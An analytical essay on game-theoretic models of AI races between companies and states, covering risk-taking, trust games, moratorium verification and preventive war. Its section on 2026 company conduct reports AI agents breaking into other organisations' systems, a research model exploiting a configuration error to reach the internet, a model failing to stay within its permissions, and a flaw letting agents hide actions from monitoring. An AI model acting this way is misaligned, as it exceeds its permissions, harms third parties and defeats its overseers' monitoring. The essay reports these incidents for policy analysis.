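Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between first and second place. With a maximum capability of 2, the average gap is about 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more companies moves its resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though that raises the question of who should control the merged team.

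More teams can, however, make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take large risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk. When capabilities are secret, a strong team can assume that it is probably ahead and give up some of its advantage for safety, so a reckless team wins only if all the teams happen to be weak. When capabilities are public, even the strongest team becomes reckless whenever its nearest rival is close, because it no longer dares to give up that advantage.

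Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk of a disaster, because a team may learn that it is comfortably ahead. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of a disaster is 56 percent if capabilities are secret and 42 percent if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy is safer mainly when enmity is high or skill matters a lot.

The safest row of the table, in which teams don't know their own capability, isn't much use as policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought it came close to describing AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. But in late 2026 companies test their models constantly and publish many of the scores.

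### When luck matters

In the basic model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the team with the lower score win sometimes. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. Suppose d is 0.1. If m is 1, the state ahead has a 52 percent chance of winning. If m is 10, the chance is 73 percent, and if m is 100, it is almost certain to win.

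A state has little reason to cut corners if doing so hardly improves its chances, so races with a low m are fairly safe. This removes the strange result for evenly matched teams, since neither can win the whole prize by being slightly more reckless. It also changes the advice about information. In the paper's main numerical example, public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because weak states stop cutting corners when they learn how far behind they are.

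The early history of the atomic bomb is an example of a low m. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. The range was so wide that nobody could tell whether skipping a safety check would help build the bomb sooner. As the estimates converged, the Americans put far more money into the project.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and each frontier model is roughly that. But the leading American companies keep overtaking one another, which suggests that a small lead today does little to predict who will be ahead next year. If so, they have less reason to take risks than talk of a race implies. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims about fast and certain progress could increase the risk.

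Its best-known historical example is the missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", perhaps hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest information might have prevented the build-up. The case shows how a state can race against a rival it wrongly believes is ahead, but it is weak evidence about safety, because a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

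The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's tests can be dangerous too, and each state takes less care because its own precautions remove only part of the danger. This seems closer to how AI works. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own) broke into other organisations' systems while companies were still testing or training the agents. A developer in second or third place can cause that kind of harm just as easily as the leader.

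### When safer technology doesn't reduce risk

Stafford and colleagues examine whether states could escape the problem by making the technology safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

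In one model of a race, states may respond to a safety improvement by taking a risk that they would otherwise have avoided. When enmity is 0.3, for example, both states always use their most powerful version of the technology if each use has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, there is a stable outcome in which neither does so until one of them has fully mastered the technology. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

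A method that stopped most AI agents from exceeding their instructions might persuade a company to release agents it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. A large enough safety improvement would still help, because once the states are using the most powerful version, further progress only makes it safer.

The effect is also weaker in the races that people fear most. When enmity is high, states are more likely to use the most powerful version whatever the danger, so making that version safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. The result is a reason to be careful about small safety improvements when rivalry is moderate, but not a good reason to stop safety research during a desperate race.

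The other main finding of the draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if the two states are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable. A capable laggard can win only by using technology it doesn't yet understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and no longer has to gamble. A laggard that is very far behind doesn't gamble either, because it would probably lose anyway. This finding conflicts with the basic model, in which a close race is always the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public.

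People seem somewhat more willing to take risks when they are behind in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which volunteers raced to develop a technology and could do so safely or unsafely. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. But the players were individuals rather than governments, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

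China's models are about seven months behind American ones and it has too few advanced chips, so it could become a capable laggard of this kind if it also came to regard an American victory as intolerable. There is little public evidence yet that it does. If that changed, keeping China slightly behind might be more dangerous than either letting it catch up or leaving it far behind. But nobody can control the gap that precisely, and Stafford and colleagues are wary of recommending that anyone try. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

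### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies are the only competitors in frontier AI whose safety decisions outsiders can even partly observe. Their actions in 2026 only partly matched the basic model's predictions.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the formula, in which a team's safety depends on its lead over rivals. Companies can easily promise to stop regardless of their rivals while the danger is distant, but they give up more by stopping when several of them are almost level. The weaker pledge doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful, because a company can take precautions that it hasn't promised to take.

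Over the summer, AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI got into computer systems without permission. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

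These incidents fit the claim that competition makes companies build systems before they can control them. They don't prove it, because a company without rivals can also make mistakes with a new technology. To measure the effect of the race, one would need to know how careful OpenAI would have been without competition from Anthropic and Google.

The companies also slowed down several times:

- In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported.
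- Later that month, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier training for several weeks.
- In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
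- Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and some reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

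These pauses count against the simplest model, in which companies that are nearly level take almost no precautions and certainly don't stop while their rivals continue. One explanation is that enmity and decisiveness are both low, because companies lose little by coming second and can soon regain the lead. Another is that teams in the basic model choose their level of safety once, with full knowledge of the danger, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic changed course after learning something alarming about their own systems.

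The companies also had selfish reasons to be careful. A company whose agents break into a stranger's computers may face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. OpenAI had seen the American government force Anthropic's models offline in June, so it had good reason to show that it could control its own. Rivals therefore didn't fully share the danger, whereas in the race model they do.

The companies also gave up little by pausing. OpenAI's eleven-day pause was about a twentieth as long as the seven-month American lead over China, and OpenAI spent it on security work it needed anyway. The company that shelved a finished model probably gave up more, since it lost sales. But the public record contains no case of a leading company stopping when it expected to lose its place permanently, which would be a much harder test.

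### Why companies might stop together

The heads of leading AI companies have said they would prefer to slow down if others did the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

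*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how two companies might stop developing more advanced AI without an agreement. Each company profits from advancing, but each advance risks a disaster that would end both businesses. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 3 percent. The company would continue if that month carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, but at 5 percent it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at around the point where the danger begins to outweigh the extra profit.

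If two rival companies are slow to learn what the other is doing, they may never stop, because a company that pauses gives its rival time to pull ahead before it reacts. They also keep going until a disaster happens if trust is so low that each thinks the other will probably never stop. But at middling levels of trust, faster news can instead tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

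This qualifies the earlier finding that information can be dangerous. A company may become reckless if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it may also be able to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. A government that wanted safer competition might therefore care more about making pauses easy to confirm than about publishing every test score.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines companies that can slow down and speed up again. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of that research. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. Secret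 internal AI models make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

The pauses of 2026 could be an early sign of this kind of restraint, since they came after the companies had seen more evidence of danger. But OpenAI restarted as soon as it thought it had dealt with the immediate problem, without waiting for anyone else, so its pause looks more like an effort to fix its own problem than joint restraint among rivals.

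### From companies to states

States may be less willing to pause than companies. OpenAI can fall behind Anthropic and remain a very valuable business, but a government may believe that it would lose its independence if it fell behind. Companies also answer to courts and customers, who have less power over a secret military programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy racing against a government that cares less about disasters will itself choose less safety than it would against another democracy.

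In other ways, states have better reasons to be careful. A company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while a government would have to live with the damage to its whole country. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if companies cared about the wider harm. A government can also slow all its domestic companies at once, so that none loses customers to the others. In the basic model, disaster is never worse than a rival's victory by more than the value of winning, so the model can't represent a government that fears disaster much more than defeat. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit to ask whether a state should race at all.

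Secrecy may be the biggest difference between a race among companies and a race among governments. OpenAI announced its pauses, and outside evaluators have seen some of its internal systems. A government project might hide both its progress and its delays, and a rival told of a pause would have little reason to believe it. Two governments could then keep racing even though each would stop if it could be sure the other had stopped.

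## Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Racing could be bad for the world and still be the right choice for each state. Advocates of racing usually think so. They may wish that nobody raced, but they can't control China, so they want the United States to race whatever China does. Critics answer that racing is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own interests. The two sides disagree about how a government should rank four outcomes: neither state races, both race, only its own state races, or only its rival does.

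### Two games

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

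Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff from racing alone is now only 2, because a state that builds superintelligence by itself may still lose control of it. A does best to hold back if B does, and prefers to race only if it expects B to race. Two outcomes can therefore last, one where both states race and one where both hold back, and the states' problem is to reassure each other that they will hold back.

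If p is the chance that B holds back, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, so A needs to be only about 11 percent sure that B will hold back. These payoffs are illustrative, and if being left behind were worth −20 to A instead of 0, A would have to be about 72 percent sure. Two states in a trust game can therefore still race because neither trusts the other enough.

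### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that racing is self-defeating. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state has reason to race only if the first superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and governments know it.
2. A rival that knows it will see the project as a threat to its survival, and may attack it or steal the results.
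3. So large an advantage requires very rapid progress, which makes the system harder to control.
4. Even a system that obeys its owners gives a few people enormous power over their own country.
5. Each state therefore prefers mutual restraint to a race, and would hold back if it expected its rival to.

The argument for racing assumes a sudden leap in AI's abilities, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But methods that controlled the previous system may fail on one that is far more capable. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely a loss of control is, only that it is more likely if advocates of racing are right that advanced AI would give a state dominance over its rivals.

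The last step doesn't follow automatically. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state concerned only with survival would build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it prefers the 10 percent risk.

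The danger of war can reverse that choice. If going ahead also carried a one-in-eight chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 21 percent, slightly higher than the risk of holding back. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 percent would also reverse it, even with no risk of war. So the conclusion depends on fairly small differences between guesses. Katzke and Futerman's claim that a "non-negligible" chance of disaster is enough to make both states prefer restraint seems hasty.

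Nor does the argument cover a government that wants supremacy instead of security, which might accept a considerable risk to rule the world.

### Granting the racers their assumptions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI is feasible soon, that it could let its owner dominate, that national security depends on who gets it, and that others may race. They still think racing is a bad idea, for three main reasons.

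A racing state faces several dangers, and making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the danger that it disobeys them. An obedient system could still serve a would-be dictator or provoke a preventive war. Rapid change could cause one social breakdown after another, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lost control without any AI rebelling. If each of these five dangers independently had a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent.

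Second, some of the remedies are political. Better AI can't by itself persuade two governments to sign a treaty, and legislatures need time to debate a law.

Third, racing makes safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of tests that detect when a system is dangerous, which are of little use if the developer won't stop. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation. Advocates of racing reply that researchers need powerful AI to study, so slowing down would slow their work too. AI could also do some of the research itself, though a racing developer would be tempted to use it to build the next model instead.

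These arguments are reasons to value a race less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing alone is also less valuable, because a decisive advantage may require a lead of many generations of AI rather than one. Rivals could prevent such a lead through theft or sabotage. An intelligence explosion might produce such a lead, but it would also make any government less likely to control the result.

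| Payoff to one state | Advocates' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column doesn't yet give a state a reason to hold back. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. Racing is never worse, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

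Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race if the state races, but only 50 percent likely if it holds back. With the values in the last column, holding back is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so holding back is better. But if the rival is 85 percent likely to race even when the state holds back, holding back is worth only 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, and racing is better.

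### Two replies from the racers

The best reply to the argument against racing is that the rival may race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and for now the evidence about China supports them, since Beijing shows few public signs of racing. An American decision to race could well change that. The reply would be much stronger if China had already moved its best chips and researchers into a secret programme, because American restraint would then have less effect on what China does.

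The other reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. In the basic race model, a larger gap makes the leader more careful. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival has little reason to wait while it falls hopelessly behind. They argue that it will hold off only if it thinks it can still win, and that in a race that close the leader has no time to spare for safety.

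Aschenbrenner's reply is a good reason to protect a lead, for example by guarding model weights, but a poor reason to accept more danger to lengthen it. The United States already leads by about seven months. A government that spends three of those months on safety has stopped putting speed first, so it is no longer racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense.

### When would a state choose to pause?

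Roussel and colleagues use a model to work out which game two states are in. A leader and a laggard each choose once, either to race or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, falls on both states. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be greater than 1.
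- **Technical uncertainty**, σ, determines how far luck can overcome the gap.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning. But if a state that raced wins, its superintelligence has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whereas the superintelligence of a winner that paused is always safe.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to

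1 / (1 + exp(−0.15 / 0.1)) ≈ 0.82.

Its payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C. Pausing is at least as good when

0.5 ≥ 0.695 − 0.123C, or equivalently when C is at least about 1.6.

Since defeat is worth 0 here, this means the drop from defeat to catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. A similar calculation shows that a state will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 8.9. Between those values, the states are in a trust game.

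The appendix's formulas give these results for different gaps:

| Gap | Both race ("Preemption") | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Only the laggard races ("Subversion") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | C below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

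*Outcomes when W = 1 and σ = 0.1*

A leader with a gap of 0.3 can pause and still have an 82 percent chance of winning if the laggard races. The laggard has almost no chance unless it races, so it will stop only if it fears catastrophe much more than the leader does. This may be the most useful result for thinking about China, which would give up its chance of catching up if it paused.

Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. If σ rises to 0.2, two evenly matched states are in a trust game once C reaches just 0.8, and both pause once it exceeds 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures doubt about who will win.

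### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Neither survey included a question about how much more dangerous superintelligence would be if a state raced to build it. Fifteen percent is a reasonable guess, but the surveys don't support it over 5 or 30 percent.

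The 15 percent also does two jobs in the model, because a state that accepts more risk gains more speed:

| Risk from racing | Trust game begins at | Both pause above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

*Values of C for two level states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1*

A more dangerous race makes an agreement more attractive, but it also makes a state less willing to stop alone, because a reckless rival would gain so much speed. If racing gave the same boost as before but carried a risk of only 5 percent, the trust game wouldn't begin until C reached 6.8.

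When both states pause in this model, they keep developing superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, until one of them wins, which is also not what people usually mean by a moratorium. If W is 1, the other loses everything. A government that thought subjugation was as bad as extinction would have a C of 0, so two such governments would race if neither was ahead. But in Katzke and Futerman's game, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence and neither state is at the other's mercy.

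If one state has really stopped, a lone racer is certain to win, so the value of racing in the model becomes 0.85 − 0.15C. A government that valued today's balance of power at 0.9 would hold back even if C were 0. If it valued that balance at 0.5, C would have to reach about 2.3 before it held back. A moratorium therefore appeals most to governments fairly content with the current balance, which may describe Washington better than Beijing.

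The model has only two players because so few countries have enough chips and talent. That is a fair description of 2026, but the choice also involves several competing companies, and other states could join. Trust becomes harder as the number of players grows. If each of three rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all three keep it is 73 percent.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a 2026 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which covers AGI and combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. It accounts for the returns that states earn from AI on the way to AGI, and for their beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. Roussel and colleagues leave out these returns, which matter because a country that stops also gives up the sales and scientific advances from each intermediate AI model. They also treat the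 cost of a catastrophe as a fact that both states know, whereas real governments may disagree about it.

### The argument over a moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's own polling, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

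James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute replied that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had presented a plan to reach superintelligence the month before, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but it applies much less to an agreement that also bound Alibaba.

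Roussel and colleagues think governments may be moving towards an agreement because they increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that followed. (Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute.) Most of this happened before Trump returned to office with a much more relaxed view of AI. The alarm over Mythos in 2026 is better evidence, because it changed the behaviour of an administration that had shown little interest in such warnings.

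### What would governments have to check?

To enforce a halt, each side would need to know where the other keeps its large clusters of AI chips, whether any cluster is training a forbidden system, and whether the other side has hidden more clusters. Satellites can help find the buildings but can't show what the chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman suggest adding outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring devices on the chips themselves.

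Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that help in a war. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and when it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

Ordinary AI has both features, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty to cover all of it. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because training it would probably require the largest data centres, and no army or business depends on it yet. A state could also keep its military AI in separate buildings, so inspectors would never see it.

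This seems too optimistic about how easily an inspector could recognise the forbidden project. In 2026 companies train frontier models in huge data centres and then sell them to ordinary customers. The training run for the next commercial model may also be a step towards superintelligence. If AI agents do much of the research, a company could also make progress by running many copies of an existing model. A treaty would need a measurable limit, such as the computing power used in one training run, but better algorithms would gradually make that limit less useful. Katzke and Futerman accept that such algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

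Imperfect checks can still be enough. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and inspections would catch a cheat 70 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77 percent, which is above the 72 percent needed in the harsher version of the trust game.

Writers disagree about how to deal with a state that cheats on an agreement. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman think the shared fear of conflict may be enough to deter cheating, since no rational state would want to restart the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps starting with severe economic sanctions, and say there are few concrete proposals.

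### Slowing down without an agreement

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" offers democracies a way to start slowing down without trusting China. If they slow down by no more than their lead, they can't fall behind, whatever Beijing does. In the trust game, this means giving up some of their advantage without risking the worst payoff.

Once the United States had used up a seven-month lead by delaying, any further delay would require China to slow down too. Estimates of the lead also vary by several months, so a cautious government would use only part of it. Qian objects that Americans may never feel far enough ahead to use any.

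The Trump administration has a different objection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese models are behind AI-based cyberattacks, and the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes Trump as saying he wants "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent's argument has some force against a long halt, because defenders need good AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. It is weaker against a delay of a few weeks for testing, especially since American companies' own AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

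### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

The two governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in California. When their officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". One would expect this reaction from the country that is behind, because a freeze would preserve the American lead. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

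Sullivan says he urged Trump's team to continue the talks, but the team wasn't particularly interested until Mythos appeared. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments can want that without giving up anything in their competition with each other.

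The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the first exchange took place in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments said they had established a regular dialogue, would hold another exchange by November, and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

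In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says that to set up an incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. In December the American task force on AI was still considering whether to recommend a legal duty to report.

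In November, Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, since inspectors need to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

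Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how to monitor compliance or what counts as a major action. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's own account promised more cooperation on AI in general terms.

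None of this slows the development of superintelligence. Bessent treated the military understanding as separate from the race, and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. The timing can't have reassured the Chinese government, which already suspects that American safety proposals are a trap.

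The talks could still build some trust. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers and Beijing promptly reported it, Washington would have a small piece of evidence that China keeps its word when doing so is embarrassing. But a government that reports accidents honestly might still hide a superintelligence project, because it would have far more to gain.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a pact on common AI standards ready for the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need both American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain, according to a Politico report relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων»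 για το AI*.

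## How a race could lead to war

A government that is losing a race to superintelligence could attack the country in the lead instead of trying to catch up. Rendall and colleagues think a race could also lead to a war neither side planned, because racing would make the balance of power harder to judge and leave officials less time to think in a crisis.

### Attacking before it is too late

War is destructive, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon explained why they sometimes can't. One reason is that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

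Suppose two equally strong states are arguing over something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war and taking all of it, but each would lose 20 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 points to each, and both would do better by splitting it equally, for 50 points each.

Now suppose one of them, the leader, will have superintelligence next year. It would then win a war 95 percent of the time, and fighting would take only 2 points from each side. Its rival could expect only 5 − 2 = 3 points from fighting, so the leader could offer it 3 points and keep 97. The leader might promise today to leave its rival 40 points, and both would prefer that to war. But nothing would make the leader keep its promise next year. The rival expects 3 points if it waits and 30 if it attacks now, so it attacks.

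The danger of nuclear war can change the result. If fighting now would do 60 points of damage to each side instead of 20, the rival can expect −10 points from attacking and 3 from waiting, so it does better to wait. Attacking makes sense here only if the damage to the rival would be less than 47 points.

The rival also has to believe the leader will get this advantage. Let q be the chance that it will, and suppose that otherwise the two states go on sharing equally. Waiting is worth 3q + 50(1 − q), or 50 − 47q. If the rival would lose 20 points by fighting, attacking is better once q is above about 43 percent. If it would lose 40 points, q has to be above about 85 percent.

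*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push a government to attack preventively, whether to secure the benefits of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. In the 1940s, the people who wanted a preventive war were in the leading country. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study finds an attack most likely if leaders believe that AI will be extremely powerful. The newsletter adds that experts who explain AI's power to officials may help them prepare, but may also make them readier to attack.

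For now, an attack seems unlikely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and doubt that a cyberattack could eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and cite Burdette and Demelash in support. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if its rival's best AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 suggests that some people in Beijing would recognise an intelligence explosion if they saw one.

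In a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: protect the target, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the attacker. These can conflict. For example, moving data centres underground makes them harder to bomb but may convince a rival that the government is planning something terrible. It is also hard to threaten retaliation for sabotage that nobody can trace.

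Reassurance would address the commitment problem most directly, if it were credible. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the United States could build a rule into its AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The models would also have to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. China would need a way to verify this, and the United States might not want to restrict itself. Sharing the system with China would be more convincing because it would prevent most of the shift in power, but the United States would then give up the advantage it had raced to gain.

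### Misjudging the balance of power

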